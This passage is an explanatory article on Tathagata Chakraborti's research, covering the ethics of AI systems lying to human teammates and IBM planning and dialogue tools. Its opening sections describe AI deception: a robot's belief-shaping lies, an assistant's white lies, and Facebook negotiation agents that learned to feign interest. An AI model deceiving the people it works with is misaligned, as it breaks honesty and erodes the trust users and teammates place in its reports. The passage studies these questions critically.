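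Doctors and patients have become much less accepting of such deception, and the law expects consent. In an English case from 1767, a surgeon committed malpractice by rebreaking a patient's leg without permission. In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), a surgeon was liable for not mentioning a 1–2% risk of paralysis, and the patient did not have to prove that she would have refused the operation if warned. Chakraborti and Kambhampati ask whether a user could consent to deception by an AI system, and what the legal outcome would be if something went wrong.

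Placebos are a better argument for deception, because they can relieve symptoms without having any clinical effect. But the ethical guidance cited in the paper reserves them for rare cases in which the condition responds well to placebos, the alternatives are ineffective or risky, and the patient strongly needs some prescription. Placebos also depend on trust, which erodes as patients learn about the practice. The philosopher Sissela Bok calls this "cumulative harm". The 2019 version adds that this harm "does not bode well" for the greater-good argument, since most people will deal with the same AI systems over long periods.

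The comparison has limits, as the paper acknowledges. Doctors and patients understand each other's roles, and the patient expects to regain independence after recovery. People generally have no such arrangement with a machine. The lie can also have a different purpose. A doctor who withholds a prognosis may be trying to protect the patient's morale, while a rescuer who falsely calls an area clear is trying to control where a colleague goes.

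### Conditions for allowing it

Chakraborti and Kambhampati ask whether a machine that can make better decisions than its team must reveal the whole truth. They leave the question open, and neither version recommends building deceptive agents. They cite Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, who argue that robots need to be able to deceive and that whether deception is ethical depends on the motive. They also remark in one passage that designers could exploit the way an artificial agent changes people's view of otherwise unacceptable behavior. But in the 2018 version, Chakraborti noted that all the scenarios came, with slight modifications, from algorithms he had developed as a student, and wrote that he "would be remiss not to consider their ethical implications".

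The workshop paper takes the clearer position that designers should either avoid such behavior or get consent in advance, and that anyone who deploys it must show that it brings benefits over repeated interactions.

An experiment by Liu, Sun and Tian (2025), in *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?*, suggests that warning people about possible deception might reduce their trust even in true signals. They studied self-driving cars that use an external display to tell other drivers whether they intend to yield. In a virtual-reality test, 24 people turned left across the path of such a car. For the twelve who did not know that the display might be false, the average gap between the two cars was 2.80 seconds with no display, 3.27 with a truthful one and 3.40 with one that was sometimes false. Truthful signals therefore produced most of the safety gain. The other twelve knew in advance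 that the display might be false. Even when every signal was true, they rated their trust in it at about 5 out of 10, compared with about 8 in the first group. The gaps were no less safe, but the two cars took longer to clear the intersection than with no display.

Kambhampati has publicly been more relaxed about white lies. He called them "part of the societal lubricant" in ASU News' *When is it OK for AI to lie?* (2019), and said that the people who make AI systems can control when those systems lie. In *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, he gives the example of a personal assistant that tells white lies to make its user eat healthily. This differs from a rescue team with a shared goal, because the user may not want to be helped through lies.

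His point about control applies better to planners, which lie only if someone programs them to, than to systems that learn from data. Facebook researchers reported in 2017 that their negotiation agents had learned to feign interest in worthless items so they could later appear to compromise, although nobody had designed them to deceive. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, calls deception an empirically demonstrated risk in language models and AI agents. It defines deception as causing false beliefs that benefit the system itself, so a lie told for the team's sake fits the definition poorly.

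*Truthful AI* (2021) sets out stricter standards for AI systems that avoid stating falsehoods. It defines an honest system as one that asserts only what it believes. This standard would rule out the false reports in the survey but allow the simplified explanation that participants liked.

*When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* (2021) also starts from Facebook's agents, and argues that a lie is unethical when it breaches trust that the speaker has invited. A car dealer may lie about the lowest acceptable price, because American buyers expect to bargain and give such claims little weight, but not about whether a mechanic has certified the airbags. Conventions differ between countries, so the same behavior by a sales chatbot could be ethical in the United States but unethical in Scandinavia, where buyers may expect full disclosure.

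By this standard, the belief-shaping lie is like the one about the airbags, because rescuers rely on each other's reports of where they have searched. The trust-based account mainly permits claims that listeners already discount, but belief shaping works only if the teammate believes the robot.

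## The move to IBM Research and the systems built there

Chakraborti's connection with IBM began while he was a student. His IBM PhD Fellowship paid him $20,000 for the 2016–2017 academic year, plus $10,000 toward his education, according to ASU News. It also gave him a mentor at the company, his former Yochan colleague Talamadupula. Chakraborti planned to start an internship in IBM's Cognitive Algorithms Department in May 2016, working on symbiotic human-AI systems. He had not yet chosen between academia and industry, but said he wouldn't be surprised to end up at IBM.

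Chakraborti soon published papers with IBM researchers. The bibliography *Tathagata Chakraborti* lists UbuntuWorld (2016), a platform for automated troubleshooting in the Ubuntu operating system, and Mr. Jones (2017), an assistant for a smart meeting room. Talamadupula co-authored both.

After his PhD, Chakraborti became a research staff member in the AI Composition Lab at IBM Research AI in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He gave that lab as his affiliation in a human study of explanations that he and colleagues presented at HRI in 2019, and he still listed IBM Research on a paper from November 2023. In October 2025 he released a preprint on how well language models process the output of software tools. His co-authors included Mayank Agarwal and Yara Rizk, who are co-inventors on his IBM patents. This suggests that he was still at IBM then, but does not establish his post in 2026.

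### Planning a conversation

Companies often build customer-service chatbots from handwritten dialogue trees, with a next message for every kind of reply. Standard tools can automate simple exchanges in which the bot collects a fixed set of details, but more complicated trees are hard to write and maintain. A company could instead train a model on old conversations, but it couldn't guarantee what the bot would do. *Planning for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Muise, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the designer describe what the bot can do and let an automated planner work out the conversation.

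Their tool is D3WA, short for Declarative Design of Dialogue Agents for Watson Assistant (IBM's chatbot platform). The designer first lists the variables the bot must track, such as a traveler's destination and dates, and then the bot's actions. A dialogue action sends the user a message, a web action calls an outside service such as a hotel booking site, and a system action applies internal logic. For each action, the designer specifies the information the bot needs beforehand, the possible outcomes, and how each outcome changes the variables.

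For example, asking a traveler for a destination could have three outcomes: the traveler names a place, no longer wants to travel, or says something the bot can't interpret. The planning model records only whether the bot has the destination, so it doesn't need a separate outcome for every city. Another part of the system stores the name, such as "Toronto". The designer also marks the outcomes that complete the conversation, and these become the planner's goal.

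Because the bot can't control how people reply, the planner produces a graph rather than a single sequence of actions. Each node is an action and each edge is a possible outcome, so the bot has a next step after any outcome in the specification. The planner computes the whole graph before anyone uses the bot, so the designer can inspect it first.

During a conversation, a program called Hovor follows the graph. It carries out the action at the current node, uses Watson Assistant's language services to decide which outcome the reply matches, updates the variables and moves along the corresponding edge. If the customer's profile lists Boston as home, the bot can treat the starting point as "maybe known" and ask whether the trip begins there, because a yes or no is easier to interpret than a place name in free text.

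Muise and colleagues measured how quickly the graph grows for a bot that helps someone inspect a car:

| Car parts to inspect | Variables | Actions | Nodes in the graph | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 15 | 44 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 31 | 114 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 63 | 272 |

Each extra part requires only one more variable and one more action but roughly doubles the number of nodes. The planner took 0.023 seconds to generate the largest graph. For a bot that recommends one of three credit cards, it used 28 variables and 17 actions to generate a graph with 482 nodes and 1,857 edges in just under a second.

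These figures compare the specification with a fully drawn tree, but a skilled programmer might instead write a loop over a list of car parts, which would also be short. The paper does not measure how much time designers save or whether customers like the resulting bots.

The planner also assumes that any possible outcome will eventually occur if the bot repeats an action often enough. This is reasonable when the bot is waiting for a busy web service, but a customer who won't give a destination may keep refusing, so the designer has to limit how often the bot repeats an action.

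D3WA could export a finished bot to Watson Assistant. In 2019 the researchers said that work on integrating parts of the project into the Watson platform itself was at an early stage of assessment.

### Repairing a faulty specification

People who tried D3WA found it hard to predict what conversations their specifications would produce. If they left out a necessary detail, the planner might return only a "no solution found" message. Even when it found a solution, the graph might not include the conversations they wanted.

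In *D3WA+* (2020), Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues added debugging tools based on their earlier work on explanation. Sreedharan and Chakraborti were again equal first authors. Model reconciliation normally corrects a person's beliefs about the agent's model, but here the designer knows what the bot should do and the specification is wrong. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues therefore describe the process as bringing the system's model closer to the user's. D3WA+ has no access to the designer's intentions, so it can help locate mistakes, but the designer has to fix them.

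D3WA+ simplifies the specification by removing variables and all the conditions that mention them. Removing conditions can make a goal easier to reach but never harder, so if the simplified version has no solution, at least one mistake must be in the part that remains. D3WA+ looks for the smallest version that still has no solution and displays it. It also finds a solution to a much more detailed version and shows where this solution fails in the full specification, and it points out a necessary intermediate step that the bot can't reach.

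In the paper's example, the designer of the car inspection bot made two mistakes. The bot never records the result of the spark plug check, and the user has no way to hand control of the conversation to the bot. As a result, neither the user nor the bot can complete the inspection. D3WA+ displays a smaller specification, in which the designer notices the missing spark plug update. Adding it to the full specification produces a working bot, but only the user can lead the conversation.

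The designer then enters a sample conversation in which the user asks "What's next?" and the bot takes over. D3WA+ adds this conversation to the planning problem as a requirement. The problem again has no solution, so the tool can use the same method to find the second mistake.

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on specifications from which they had deleted conditions:

| Bot | Share of the specification left to inspect | Time to find it |
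|---|---|---|
| Car inspection | 12–15% | 111–237 s |
| Data science assistant | 6% | 9–23 s |
| Credit card recommendation | 0.1–3% | 29–1,107 s |

The reduction is largest for the credit card bot, where a designer might have to inspect 5 conditions instead of more than 2,000. However, one credit card problem took over 18 minutes, and another, which is not in the table, exceeded the one-hour limit. The paper describes the method as fast enough for real-time use, which is true of the data science assistant but not of the slowest cases.

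The researchers also repaired three car inspection bots with several possible faults, using D3WA+'s output at each step. They fixed two completely and made two repairs to the third before the tool ran out of time. They left a study with professional dialogue designers for later, so the evidence shows that D3WA+ narrows the search for a mistake, but not that it helps designers find the mistake sooner.

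### Asking a language model for the fix

Suggesting a repair is harder than locating a fault, because many different changes can make a planning model work. If a cleaning robot can't reach a room, removing either a chair or a wall from the robot's path could solve the problem. A search algorithm treats these changes as equally good, although a person would normally remove only the chair. In *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?* (2023), Caglar, Belhaj, Chakraborti and colleagues tested whether large language models could pick the more plausible repair. The paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2024.

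The researchers took solvable problems in five domains and deleted one to four facts from the starting state. They asked for changes that would either make the problem solvable again or make a particular plan work. A repair was sound if it did what was asked, and reasonable if it also used only changes the researchers had defined as realistic.

They compared three methods. In one, the language model proposed a repair by itself. In another, a search algorithm found sound repairs and the language model chose among them. In the third, the language model ranked up to 20 changes and the search algorithm looked for a sound repair that used them. The paper gives these totals for GPT-4:

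| Method | Sound repairs of 564 unsolvable problems | Of these, reasonable | Sound repairs for 563 invalid plans | Of these, reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 399 | 136 | 493 | 264 |
| Search, then GPT-4 chooses | 198 | 78 | 170 | 110 |
| GPT-4 ranks changes, then search | 270 | 56 | 375 | 278 |

Caglar and colleagues had expected the combined methods to do better, because those methods return only sound repairs. But the searches often ran out of time or computing budget and returned nothing. GPT-4 alone found the largest number of sound repairs in these totals, although only about a quarter of its answers for unsolvable problems were both sound and reasonable. For invalid plans, having GPT-4 rank changes before the search gave slightly more reasonable repairs than GPT-4 alone.

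The paper's totals for the method in which GPT-4 chooses also disagree with its results by domain. For unsolvable problems, the results for the five domains add up to 464 sound repairs, not 198, and the higher figure would put this method ahead of GPT-4 alone. It would still have fewer reasonable repairs, 81 against 136. For invalid plans, GPT-4 alone has more sound repairs and more reasonable ones whichever figures are right.

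GPT-3.5 found 276 sound repairs for 484 unsolvable problems, but only 9 of those repairs were reasonable. GPT-4 did much better, though its performance was still erratic. In a standard delivery domain, just 1 of its 65 sound repairs was reasonable, compared with 28 of 77 in a simplified version. Caglar and colleagues suggest letting the language model propose repairs and using a separate program to check them, which would avoid most of the searching.

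These results come from models that are now several generations old. GPT-4 could read at most 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time in this experiment, so it could not process some of the larger problems. Current models accept far longer inputs, and their rates of sound and reasonable repairs could be very different. Checking a proposed repair is useful regardless of the model's age, because a checker can reject an unsound repair from any source.

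### From English to commands

Chakraborti also worked on software that turns ordinary English into instructions a computer can execute. One example is CLAI, an assistant for Bash, a program in which people control a computer by typing commands. *Project CLAI* (Agarwal, Barroso and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a collection of "skills" that monitor what the user types. Each skill can suggest a response with a confidence score, and a central program decides which suggestions to display. The user can accept a suggested command, reject it or ask for an explanation.

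Some CLAI skills translate English requests, while others look up error messages or search the manuals. The cloudbot skill uses a planner to work out the steps for putting an application on a cloud service, so the user doesn't have to write the script. In an internal IBM survey, more than 75% of respondents expected an answer within three seconds. CLAI also continued the work on UbuntuWorld, which had combined planning, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), and information from an online help forum.

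In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, hosted a competition to translate English into Bash. Agarwal, Chakraborti and colleagues (2021) report in *NeurIPS 2020 NLC2CMD Competition* that 20 teams signed up and nine completed the final phase. Teams trained their systems on a version of a dataset with about 10,000 pairs of English descriptions and commands. The final test had more than 1,800 examples and included 27 Bash programs missing from the main training data.

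Scoring was difficult because different commands can do the same thing. The organizers considered running each command and comparing the results, but this would have required a carefully isolated test system. They instead checked whether an answer used the right program and flags (the short options that change what a program does) and ignored details such as file names, reasoning that a user who knows the program and flags can fill in the rest.

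For a command that uses one program, the score is

confidence × ½ × (1 + (2 × shared flags − all distinct flags) / N),

where N is the number of flags in whichever command has more. An answer with the wrong program scores minus its confidence. Suppose the correct command for extracting an archive is "tar -xf", but a system answers "tar -cf" with full confidence. The commands share one flag out of three distinct ones, so the answer scores 0.25, even though it would create an archive instead of extracting one. If a system offered several answers and any scored above zero, only the best one counted. A good score therefore did not mean that a user could safely run whichever command came first.

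The competition also measured energy use, because command-line assistants have to run on ordinary computers. *NL2CMD* (2023) later tested several systems on the competition's data. The best one combined several Transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Before training it, the researchers replaced specific details such as file names with placeholders.

### Workflows, temporal logic and patents

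Business processes can also have uncertain outcomes, such as a service that fails or an application that needs further checks. D3BA extends D3WA to these processes. According to Muise and colleagues, it imports skills from a catalog and combines them with an existing process. It relies more on web and system actions than on conversation, they write. Chakraborti was the first author of the main D3BA paper, which appeared at a business process management workshop in 2020.

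Another tool, NL2LTL, converts English instructions into linear temporal logic, which can express requirements about the order of events, such as that a manager must eventually review every request or that payment must never come before approval. Francesco Fuggitti and Chakraborti presented NL2LTL as a Python package at AAAI in 2023. A year later, they and three other researchers demonstrated a system that combined temporal logic with English instructions to help people choose among plans.

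A list of Chakraborti's patents contains six issued between 2023 and July 2025, including inventions for command-line assistants and for chatbots that recognize several requests in one message. The latest is US patent 12,346,663, "Explaining natural-language-to-flow pipelines", issued to IBM on July 1, 2025, according to a second list. Four of his co-inventors, including Michelle Brachman and Arunima Chaudhary, had also worked with him on a 2023 paper about explanations for users of natural-language systems. A patent does not show that IBM used the invention in a product.

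### Workshops on mixed reality

Outside his work on IBM software, Chakraborti helped organize a workshop series on virtual, augmented and mixed reality for human-robot interaction, continuing an interest from the last part of his dissertation. He organized the first workshop, at the 2018 HRI conference, with Tom Williams, Daniel Szafir and Ben Amor, a member of his dissertation committee. Chakraborti, Williams and Szafir were involved again in 2019 and 2020, with other researchers. In 2023 the three published a survey of the field with Michael Walker and Thao Phung in *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction* that classifies the virtual elements designers can use.
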